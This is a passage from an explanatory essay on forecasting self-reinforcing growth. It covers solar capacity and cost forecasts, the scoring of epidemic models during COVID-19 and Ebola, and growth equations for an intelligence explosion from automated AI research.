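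A falling growth rate also does not imply a ceiling. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) compared the exponential and logistic models with a power law, in which the growth rate falls but growth never stops (a growth exponent below 1). The fall had also paused in the figures that Hansen and colleagues printed, where capacity grew by 43 per cent in 2012, 38 per cent in 2013, 28 per cent in 2014 and 29 per cent in 2015. Assuming that the 2015 rate would last another ten years would have given a forecast of 2,835 GW for the end of 2025, when actual capacity was around 2,800 GW.

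The choice of trend matters a great deal here too. Using the 30-year average of 44 per cent instead gives about 8,800 GW, about three times the actual figure. The recent rate was therefore the better guide for solar, whereas the long-run average was better for World3's industrial output. There seems to be no general rule for choosing between them in advance.

Hansen and colleagues ran a kind of hindcast. They fitted logistic curves to European hydropower and world nuclear capacity using only data from before 1985, and got ceilings within 20 per cent of the true ones. But by their own estimates, growth had already peaked in both cases, with inflection points in the late 1960s for hydropower and in 1982 or 1983 for nuclear. As with consumer durables, the method worked once the peak was in the data, so the test gave them little information about a technology that might not have peaked yet.

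A temporary fall in solar installations can look like a lasting peak, as it did in Europe. In one study's data, European solar additions fell from 22 GW in 2011 to 7 GW in 2014, and the fitted ceiling for total capacity was 95 to 104 GW. *Outlook of solar energy in Europe based on economic growth characteristics*, a later study by Madsen and Hansen, still reported clear signs of saturation when capacity had reached 110 GW. In 2025 alone, the European Union installed almost 70 GW.

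### Forecasting the cost instead

Forecasts of solar costs have a better record, at least when they came from simple models. Large energy-economy models forecast much too slow a fall. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 scenarios from nine teams whose models of this kind inform international climate policy. On average, the scenarios had the cost of solar systems falling by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6 per cent. It actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over a decade, that reduces the cost by 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the average forecast rate.

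The large models often included Wright's law, but their builders limited its effect, some by setting a floor on costs and others by capping the speed of deployment. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors.

They use Wright's law without setting a minimum cost, and add a random term so that the method produces a range of costs instead of a single figure. In earlier work, researchers had tested the method by picking a past date, estimating the parameters from data available then, and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from other dates, making about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell inside the 95 per cent ranges.

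This is a much tougher test than checking for a good fit, but the results are still hindcasts. The method requires future deployment as an input, and the tests used the real figures. They therefore show how well someone could have forecast the cost of solar power if they already knew how much of it the world would install. Way and colleagues also cite a real out-of-sample forecast, made in 2010 with the plain version of Wright's law. Its estimate of solar costs in 2020 was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the large models at the time.

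An even simpler method is the general form of Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the level of output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with Wright's law on the same data. The errors of the two methods are highly correlated, and Way and colleagues describe their accuracy as similar, even though Wright's law should be more accurate because it uses information about future production.

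If output grows exponentially at rate g, cumulative output X is proportional to e^(gt). Wright's law makes cost proportional to X^(−b), and therefore to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of b·g. While output keeps growing exponentially, the cost data can't show whether installing panels made them cheaper or whether they would have become cheaper anyway. If they would have, the reinforcing loop is much weaker than it looks. Way and colleagues accept that experience doesn't directly cause costs to fall and is mostly a proxy for things that do, such as research and effort.

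The two laws will give different forecasts once deployment slows, which has to happen fairly soon. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) calculates that at current exponential growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

Experts forecast energy technology costs less accurately than either Wright's law or Moore's law. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took earlier expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies, generated forecasts from both laws as of various past years, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. Despite their worse record, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030.

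However, every method, including the two laws, underestimated progress in almost every technology. This is slightly at odds with the well-behaved errors in the larger test. One explanation is that energy technologies progressed unusually fast that decade and tended to do so together, so six of them amount to fewer than six independent cases. One of the researchers makes a similar point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* and says more research is needed.

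### Countries that slow down and speed up again

Cost forecasts don't predict how much solar power the world will install. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) studied this question using individual countries, some of which were much further along than the world as a whole. They measured how fast growth was at its steepest in countries where it had stabilised after its initial acceleration. This avoids the worst problem with S-curves, because differently shaped curves fitted to the same data have fairly similar maximum slopes even when their ceilings differ.

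At its fastest, solar power in a typical country grew each year by an amount equal to 0.6 per cent of the country's electricity supply. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach a higher maximum, so rapid early growth was a poor guide to later growth. Cherp and colleagues concluded that the world would struggle to match the faster climate scenarios.

World solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, to about 2,800, which was over 8 per cent of all electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The increase was therefore about 1.8 per cent of world supply, three times the typical national maximum of a few years earlier. Estimating a technology's growth rate is safer than estimating its final level, but growth rates can change too.

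Some of the same researchers have since built a model that allows for this. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that wind and solar power grow in pulses in many countries. Installations accelerate, peak and slow down, and then a new policy sets off another burst. A logistic curve fitted before the first peak usually forecasts too much growth, and one fitted just after it forecasts too little, because the curve levels off permanently when growth has only paused.

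Their model, PROLONG, first finds the year when each country's growth became consistent and discards the erratic earlier data. It then trains a machine-learning method on 13,000 simulated worlds of 150 countries each, in which every country follows either one S-curve or two in succession. The method learns how incomplete national records relate to the eventual global curve, then makes projections from the real national records.

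Jakhmola and colleagues tested the model by giving it data up to 2015 and comparing its projections for 2023 with the actual shares of world electricity.

| | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG, middle estimate | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

The model also beat simpler curves on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. These results are impressive, but they are hindcasts. The modellers had already seen countries slow down and speed up again, and they built that pattern into the model. They also tried versions with different kinds of national curve and kept the best one for each technology. An exponential fitted to all the data up to 2015 is also a weak baseline, because the growth rate had by then dropped well below its earlier average.

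The model's forecasts for the future are a better test, and they may already be too low. Its middle estimate for solar is 12.3 per cent of world electricity in 2030, with a 50 per cent range of 10.6 to 14.8. Reaching 12.3 per cent from over 8 per cent in 2025 requires a rise of less than 0.9 percentage points a year, but the share rose by about 1.4 points a year between 2023 and 2025. If that pace continues, solar's share in 2030 will be slightly above the 50 per cent range. The 90 per cent range for 2050 is 9.8 to 46.5 per cent, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't rule out much. Jakhmola and colleagues warn that the model can't anticipate geopolitical upheavals, and the Hormuz crisis has since occurred. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the IEA's latest Outlook stresses the "profound uncertainty" the crisis has created.

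### The half of the loop that nobody measured

Researchers have measured how deployment affects cost in dozens of technologies over decades, so they know roughly how strong the effect is and how far a forecast based on it tends to miss. They have no comparable record for the other half of the feedback loop, the effect of cost on deployment, which matters just as much.

Suppose that yearly additions rise by e per cent whenever cost falls by 1 per cent. Additions are then proportional to C^(−e), and Wright's law makes C proportional to X^(−b). Putting the two together gives

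dX/dt = k·X^(b·e)

This is the basic growth equation, with a growth exponent m equal to b times e. If cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, b is 0.32, and growth is exponential when e is about 3.1. With the same e, an 18 per cent fall gives an m of 0.89, so percentage growth gradually slows. A 22 per cent fall gives an m of 1.11, and capacity goes to infinity at a finite date. A forecaster therefore can't tell which kind of growth to expect even when b is well measured, and e is much more uncertain. The value of e depends on subsidies, power grids and how governments respond when panels get cheap.

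Way and colleagues warn that small errors can grow quickly in most large energy models, because cost and deployment each determine the other in the following year. Modellers then need limits to keep the results sensible, and the choice of limits strongly influences the answer. Way and colleagues avoid this by specifying deployment scenarios themselves and forecasting only the cost. So the best-tested method in the field forecasts the likely cost of solar power if the world installs a given amount, but not how fast the transition will go. Even with deployment fixed, the 95 per cent range for 2050 in their fastest scenario runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

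That option isn't available when the question is how fast the loop runs, as it is with AI that speeds up AI research. The model has to include the whole loop, and if nobody has measured the loop's strength, the modeller has to choose a number by judgement. Any range around the forecast then reflects the modeller's opinion about that number, whereas the ranges for solar costs come from thousands of past errors.

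It also takes a long time to measure a feedback loop. Way and colleagues point out that the vast majority of technologies have shown no lasting fall in cost after inflation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) notes that solar and nuclear power emerged at roughly the same time. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, about $1,910 in 2013 money. A modeller then had no cost record to show that solar power would become more than a thousand times cheaper while nuclear power became more expensive.

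## Epidemics and compartmental models

The feedback loop in an epidemic is much faster than the one in solar power. Infected people infect others within days, health agencies publish new counts every week, and forecasters learn within a month how accurate their forecasts were. As a result, more forecasts have been scored against outcomes for epidemics than for any other use of compartmental models. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes a collection that held over 92 million predictions from 110 COVID-19 models by May 2022.

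### The SIR model and the reproduction number

The SIR model sorts a population of N people into three stocks: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Two flows connect them:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

β is the number of people whom one infected person would infect each day if everybody else were susceptible. γ is the rate at which infected people recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The term β·S·I/N contains both kinds of loop. More infected people cause more infections, but each infection also leaves fewer people to infect.

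The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible. In this model it equals β/γ. The effective reproduction number is the same average under current conditions, after immunity and control measures have lowered it. With immunity alone it is R₀·S/N, and the second equation becomes

dI/dt = γ·I·(R₀·S/N − 1)

Infections rise while the effective number is above 1, peak when it reaches 1 and then fall.

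Suppose ten people in a city of one million catch a disease that lasts five days on average, and nobody changes their behaviour. The table gives the course of the epidemic for four values of R₀.

| R₀ | Early doubling time (days) | Day of peak | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 57 | 153,000 | 797,000 |
| 1.8 | 4.3 | 69 | 118,000 | 732,000 |
| 1.6 | 5.8 | 89 | 81,000 | 642,000 |
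| 1.4 | 8.7 | 125 | 45,000 | 511,000 |

Lowering R₀ from 1.6 to 1.4 delays the peak by five weeks and nearly halves its height. The effect is large because growth depends on how far R₀ exceeds 1, and this one-eighth cut in R₀ removes a third of that excess.

Early estimates of R₀ often differ by much more than this. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, estimated R₀ for Sierra Leone at 2.53, with a 95 per cent range of 2.41 to 2.67. *Understanding Ebola* lists two other estimates for Sierra Leone, 2.02 and 1.4. Both fall well outside that range, which covers only the uncertainty within one model. The lowest estimate came from a model in which people mix in clusters instead of at random.

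### Spain in March 2020

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could forecast the turning point of a growing epidemic. They added a fourth group to the SIR model, for susceptible people in confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave at rate p, so in the long run a share p/(p+q) of them is still exposed, and the reproduction number falls towards R₀·p/(p+q). Confinement stops the epidemic if this value is below 1, but if it is above 1, confinement only slows the growth, which continues until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

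Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that the epidemic is under control. With one set of parameters from Castro and colleagues' fit, infections first grow at a continuously compounded rate of about 40 per cent a day and eventually at about 2 per cent, which is still fast enough to double them every month.

Researchers fitted a compartmental model to Spain's official daily counts up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the national lockdown began, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of parameter values with a probability for each. The model matched the past data closely, but its 95 per cent range for the future ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Confinement produced a peak in only 26 per cent of the projections.

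Cases did peak, around 18 April. This doesn't prove the 26 per cent estimate wrong, because one event can't test a probability and because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

The forecasts improved only a little after the peak. A fit made on the peak day had diverged from the actual counts about two weeks later. Three weeks after the peak, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months, centred on the end of October. By the end of October, Spain was in a second wave, which the model could not produce.

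Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic that confinement failed to control, then fitted the same model to the growth phase of the simulated data, which had no errors or gaps. The fit still gave a 3 per cent chance that confinement had worked. Adding days of data sometimes widened the range of predicted outcomes.

Their fitted rates also imply an R₀ of about 20, when most estimates for the original coronavirus were between 2 and 3. The implied value is probably so high because official records were slow to remove recovered patients. Castro and colleagues warn that such parameters are "effective" values that make the curve fit and needn't match the real rates. A forecaster who put the true R₀ into this model might well get a worse forecast, just as using a more accurate ceiling worsened the forecast for colour television.

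Other kinds of models have the same problem. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested an SEIR model (SIR with an extra group for people who are infected but not yet infectious), a statistical model and a combination of the two just before a sharp rise in transmission. All three missed the rise because there was no sign of it in the data yet.

### Scoring the forecasts of deaths

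The Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory launched in April 2020, collected forecasts every week before anybody knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The 28 included the Hub's own combined forecast and a simple baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes.

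Each team submitted a set of ranges as well as a single number. Lower scores are better, and a forecast's score rises both when it misses the actual figure and when its ranges are wide.

| Average score | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Across the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at 20 weeks was about three to four times the one-week level. But the baseline's error grew even faster over the first month, so the models had a larger advantage over it at four weeks than at one.

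The combined forecast had 39 per cent less error than the baseline over the whole period. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline. Neither compartments alone nor extra data, such as records of people's movements, guaranteed a good result. Of two SEIR-type models, IHME-SEIR had 21 per cent less error than the baseline and UCLA-SuEIR had 37 per cent more. The top group included both mechanistic models and models that mostly extended patterns in the data.

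Most teams were overconfident. Their 95 per cent ranges should have contained the actual number 95 per cent of the time, but for three models the figure was below 35 per cent. For the combined forecast it was 90 per cent, but that forecast was generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves, its 95 per cent ranges contained fewer than 80 per cent of the results.

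### Why cases were harder

Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases, made between July 2020 and December 2021. Of the just over 20 teams' models in each comparison, only seven beat the same kind of baseline for the states and 11 for the whole country. Accuracy was worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling.

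The forecasts also predicted the direction of change poorly. Forecasts of an increase were most common in weeks that turned out to be peaks. The baseline, which never predicts a change, beat most models during rises and falls, but only because its forecast ranges were wider.

In November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the combined forecast's 95 per cent range for the following week contained fewer than half of the reported case counts across states and territories. After several more failures of this kind, CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted, just before Omicron caused a surge in cases, had the worst score of any set.

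Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, largely because people who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive weeks earlier. Forecasters can therefore already see many of the infections that will cause next month's deaths. They had no reliable early signal of that kind for cases. Much of the good record on deaths thus depends on the known delay between cases and deaths, and doesn't show that the models could foresee a change in transmission.

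### Scoring projections by their assumptions

From February 2021, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tried to look much further ahead by asking several teams to project the same four scenarios for 12 to 52 weeks. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two uncertain conditions, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant.

Howerton and colleagues (2023) tested these conditional projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They first checked whether actual conditions fell between those assumed in the scenarios. If two scenarios assumed that vaccination would reach 70 and 80 per cent, for example, they checked whether the actual figure fell between the two. Actual values fell within the assumed range for 14 of the 19 conditions they could check. They then scored the projections only for the scenarios closest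 to reality, and only until an unexpected variant became dominant, which happened in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average.

In the remaining weeks, the combined projection had 46 per cent less error for cases than a flat line from the starting level, 39 per cent less for hospital admissions and 58 per cent less for deaths. But a flat line is an easy benchmark to beat over several months. Compared with the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, a harder benchmark that used newer data, the projections had 48 per cent more error for cases, 41 per cent more for admissions and about twice as much for deaths.

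The combined projection got the direction (rising, flat or falling) right in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing and 34 per cent for assuming the current trend would continue. It predicted only 24 per cent of the increases, which matter most to a hospital.

Howerton and colleagues also checked whether more realistic assumptions produced better projections, as they should if the models work for the right reasons. The realistic scenarios scored best in only 57 per cent of comparisons. Sometimes a projection based on a wrong assumption was more accurate, presumably because another error offset it. They acknowledge that choosing the realistic scenarios afterwards could bias the comparison with forecasts in the projections' favour.

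The Delta and first Omicron waves show how much projections can depend on factors outside their scenarios. For Delta, the teams' assumptions covered its true contagiousness, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, and people had become less cautious during a quiet early summer. For the first Omicron wave, the projections worked well over three months and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. The teams had early data from South Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

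More recent rounds have had similar trouble with timing. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine teams' June 2024 projections with what happened over the following year. All six scenarios had the main peak in December or January, but the largest actual wave came in August, with a smaller one in January. Following the scenarios, every team had assumed that the virus would escape immunity at a steady rate, but a variant with strong immune escape arrived in summer and one with weak immune escape arrived in winter.

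The 95 per cent ranges for weekly deaths nevertheless contained close to 95 per cent of the results. The ranges were wide. In the scenario most like the previous year, the range for deaths over the whole year was 17,000 to 98,000. Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, report similar results for the year before. Their projections captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but missed COVID-19's several waves.

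Loo and colleagues argue that the value of such projections is in comparing policies. They estimate, for example, that vaccinating everybody would cut deaths by 13 to 16 per cent compared with no vaccine recommendation. Their argument may be right, since an error in the timing of a wave could affect both policies about equally. But only one of the policies was carried out, so the comparison has not been tested.

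### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, CDC used a spreadsheet model to make its best-known epidemic projection. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody took further action or changed their behaviour. They estimated that true cases were about 2.5 times reported cases, which gave 1.4 million. Newspapers mostly used the larger figure.

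Their compartmental model added an incubation stage. It divided patients into those in treatment units, those at home with some protection against spreading the disease, and those at home without any. Patients in the last group infected the most people, partly through unsafe burials.

The model did well over about two weeks. Using data to late August, it forecast 2,618 cases for Liberia on 9 September, about 9 per cent above the count of 2,407, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone on 13 September, about 7 per cent below the count of 1,620.

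It did less well over a month. It projected about 8,000 reported cases for 30 September. Columbia Journalism Review gives the actual count as 7,178, which probably included Guinea, the third affected country. If so, the other two countries had at most about 6,400 cases, and the projection was at least a quarter too high.

Akst reports in *Study: Ebola Predictions Overstated* that the three countries had a combined 25,178 cases by 1 April 2015. The final total was about 28,600, including about 24,800 in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The fair comparison is between that 24,800 and the projected 550,000, since both are counts of reported cases. The projection was about 22 times too high.

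A simple exponential would have forecast no better. Meltzer and colleagues reported that cases in the two countries together doubled every 20 days. At that rate, 8,000 cases on 30 September become about 390,000 by 20 January. With a doubling time of just over 18 days, they become 550,000. Shortening the doubling time by less than two days therefore adds 160,000 cases, and CDC's estimate for Liberia alone ranged from 15 to 20 days.

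### Whether the warning changed the outcome

The modellers defend their forecasts by saying that they assumed no further action would be taken, and that people did then act. "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change," Meltzer told Scientific American in *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. About 3,000 American military personnel went to West Africa to help build treatment units and train staff. Global News' *CDC chief drops worst case Ebola estimate* reported that in November, CDC director Tom Frieden said he no longer expected the projections to come true.

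*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a review written after the epidemic by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, credits the projection, among other things, with persuading American officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion by March 2015. If the warning brought that aid and the aid stopped the epidemic, the projection was wrong partly because people acted on it.

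The original paper stated the condition in its abstract and added that the higher projections would become very unlikely once the planned measures were in place. It also suggested limiting projections to about three months, though its headline figure was for a date nearly five months after the data ended.

The timing fits the defence much better in Sierra Leone than in Liberia. Confirmed cases in Sierra Leone peaked in the last week of November, after aid had begun to arrive. In Liberia they peaked in the first week of September, before CDC published its warning, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*. Confirmed counts depend on how many samples laboratories can test, so the exact week is uncertain. But *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) also describes a decline by October in the county around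 the capital, which had about half of Liberia's cases. The warning can't have caused a decline that began before it, and Liberia accounted for three quarters of the cases projected for the end of September.

This was hard to see at the time. Althaus found no fall in Liberia's effective reproduction number by the end of August. In November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) still reported that models gave different answers for the country.

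CDC's estimate of how many cases the response prevented gives the defence some support. The later review estimates that treatment units, community care and safe burials together prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. Each of those cases would have led to others, so the number eventually prevented was larger. But the estimate also depends on a model of what would have happened without the response, so it can't independently confirm the first projection.

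### Judging a forecast that alters behaviour

A public forecast can change the epidemic it describes. A frightening forecast makes people more careful, which lowers transmission. Few epidemic models include this balancing loop. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* criticises modellers for typically projecting what would happen without a policy but not with it. Once governments adopted the policy, nobody could test the no-policy projection.

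Modellers can avoid this by publishing scenarios both with and without action, as Meltzer and colleagues did. In one of their scenarios with action, the share of patients in treatment units rises slowly from 10 per cent in September to 70 per cent in late December, and new cases peak at 1,335 a day. The worst weeks in Liberia and Sierra Leone, added together, had about 135 confirmed cases a day. Including probable and suspected cases might double that, but it would still be far below the scenario's peak.

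Even this is not a fair test, because isolation rose faster than the scenario assumed. According to the later review, about 20 per cent of Liberia's patients were in treatment units by October and another 35 per cent were in community care or similar settings, whereas the scenario assumed that a third or less were isolated at that stage. A fair test would rerun the original model with each week's actual isolation rates.

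Two other checks don't require rerunning anything. One is to look at the first few weeks of a forecast, which are mostly free of the problem because infections that have already happened will become cases whatever people do next. The other is to look at the order of events, as in Liberia, because people can't respond to a warning before they hear it. Comparing places that received the same warning but different amounts of help would be better still, if their epidemics were otherwise similar.

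A modeller who claims that a warning worked should have said in advance what result would count as success. Otherwise the modeller can claim success whatever the count, by crediting the forecast if it is high and the warning if it is low.

### Combined forecasts, new data and thresholds

Combining forecasts was the most dependable improvement in the record. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the median of the submitted models, which limits the effect of any one extreme forecast. Its combined forecast of deaths ranked first less often than any other model's, but it ranked in the top half more than 75 per cent of the time and was the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

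The method of combining models matters when they disagree. If one model projects 90 to 110 deaths and another projects 190 to 210, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 140 to 160, which lies outside both. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both original ranges in the forecast. The Scenario Hub used a version of the second method that drops the most extreme values, and Howerton and colleagues found that it outperformed the alternatives they tried. Its 95 per cent ranges contained about 79 per cent of outcomes, compared with roughly 40 per cent for a typical single model.

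It has been hard to improve ensemble forecasts reliably by giving more weight to the models that have done best lately. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried six weighting schemes on forecasts of American influenza admissions over three winters. At the national level, the unweighted median had 26 to 44 per cent less error than the baseline. At least one weighted ensemble beat that median each winter, but none did so in all three. The best scheme in 2024–25 had 20 per cent less error than the median, but it would have had more than twice the median's error in 2022–23.

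Combining models also can't remove a mistake they all share, such as assuming a steady rate of immune escape. It may work better when the models fail in different ways. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) reports that combined models performed strongly three to four weeks ahead and were better at anticipating regional turning points. The 133 weekly forecasts were made after the fact, but they were a fairly strict test because each used only data up to its own date.

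Refitting the models every week helped too. The four-week forecasts' advantage over the Scenario Hub's projections roughly indicates how much, although the two also differed in their methods. New data are especially useful when the timing of a wave varies. In *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, the last three American influenza seasons compared peaked in early December, late December and early February. In the latest season, a method that projects patterns in recent data, without compartments, beat both the baseline and one of the best established models over the first five weeks.

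Forecasters can refit a model only to outcomes they have already observed. In an epidemic, they observe new outcomes every week in dozens of places, so after an error of a few weeks they still have time to correct the next forecast. A fast transition that happens only once would allow far fewer corrections.

Over longer periods, the models' most useful results were often thresholds instead of dates. If a share f of patients is isolated and infects nobody, the reproduction number falls to R₀(1 − f), which is below 1 when f exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. With Althaus's estimates, that threshold is 37 per cent of patients in Liberia and 60 per cent in Sierra Leone. In practice some isolated patients still infect others, so the true requirement is higher, and Meltzer and colleagues put it at about 70 per cent.

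The later review quotes an assessment that this prediction of a tipping point proved accurate. That seems too generous about the exact threshold, since Liberia's cases were already falling when about 55 per cent of patients were isolated. But the threshold gave officials a target they could use without knowing how many cases there would be in January, and its error of 15 percentage points was small compared with the 22-fold error in the case count.

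## Growth equations for automated AI research

The equations for automated AI research have a threshold too. AI progress keeps speeding up above the threshold until the equation no longer holds, and slows below it. The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. If designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task can design a better machine, which can design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

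AI systems now do enough AI research for the loop to matter in practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that full automation could compress years of AI progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The governance institute GovAI, which published a summary of the paper, reports Anthropic's figures that AI systems completed 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

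### From research effort to a growth equation

The mathematics comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software quality, usually measured as how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. E is research effort, and δ scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling.

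Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Effort then depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run. If C is computing power, E equals C·A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into Jones's equation and holding C fixed gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), where c = δ·C^λ

This is the basic growth equation again, with growth exponent m = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

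Chan and colleagues use central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software quality doubles, research effort doubles too, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. But ideas are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If β were 1.5 instead, each doubling would take 7 per cent longer than the last.

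This is a stock-and-flow model with one stock, software quality. Research progress adds to the stock, and the size of the stock sets the rate of progress. Nothing drains it, though Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a modeller could add a drain. An algorithm that worked well for a small model may work badly for a large one, so some old progress loses its value as companies scale up.

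The equation describes efficiency rather than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the result an efficiency explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But he says this leaves the intelligence explosion itself without a model.

### How the date depends on λ − β

If g is the current growth rate of A, continuously compounded, A becomes infinite in the equation after a time of 1/((λ − β)·g). A current doubling time of 4.5 months means growth of 15.4 per cent a month. The table gives the date when A becomes infinite for several values of λ − β, and the level of the software at points before then, with the starting level set to 1.

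| λ − β | Months to singularity | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 16.7 | 1.66 | 3.1 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 1.62 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 1.60 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 0 | never | 1.59 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| −0.1 | never | 1.57 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

After three months, the top and bottom rows differ by only 6 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of software progress. Yet one reaches a singularity in under a year and a half, while growth in the other has already begun to slow. After a year they are easy to tell apart, but by then the fastest case is less than five months from its singularity.

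The predicted date also depends on how "doubling time" is defined. In the table, 4.5 months is the doubling time at today's rate of growth. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling in the top row takes only 3.9 months. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes at 19.0 months instead of 16.7. Chan and colleagues also use 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling. They add up nine doublings, each 76 per cent as long as the last, and get about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

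### Where the estimates come from

Researchers estimate r by comparing past software progress with the research effort behind it. If software quality has grown at a steady percentage rate, extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the number of times quality doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. If quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

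Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison, using the number of human researchers to stand for effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so r was probably above 1. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite come from historical data on three AI fields and have central values of about 1.2 to 1.9, according to a Chinese news report by 董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026). Their own λ and β give 1.39, towards the lower end. (Eth and Davidson are also among the paper's 22 authors, so it isn't a fully independent check on their earlier work.)

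*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) discusses estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three give a substantial chance that r is above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because a count of papers in one field misses ideas from other fields and what companies learn from academic work.

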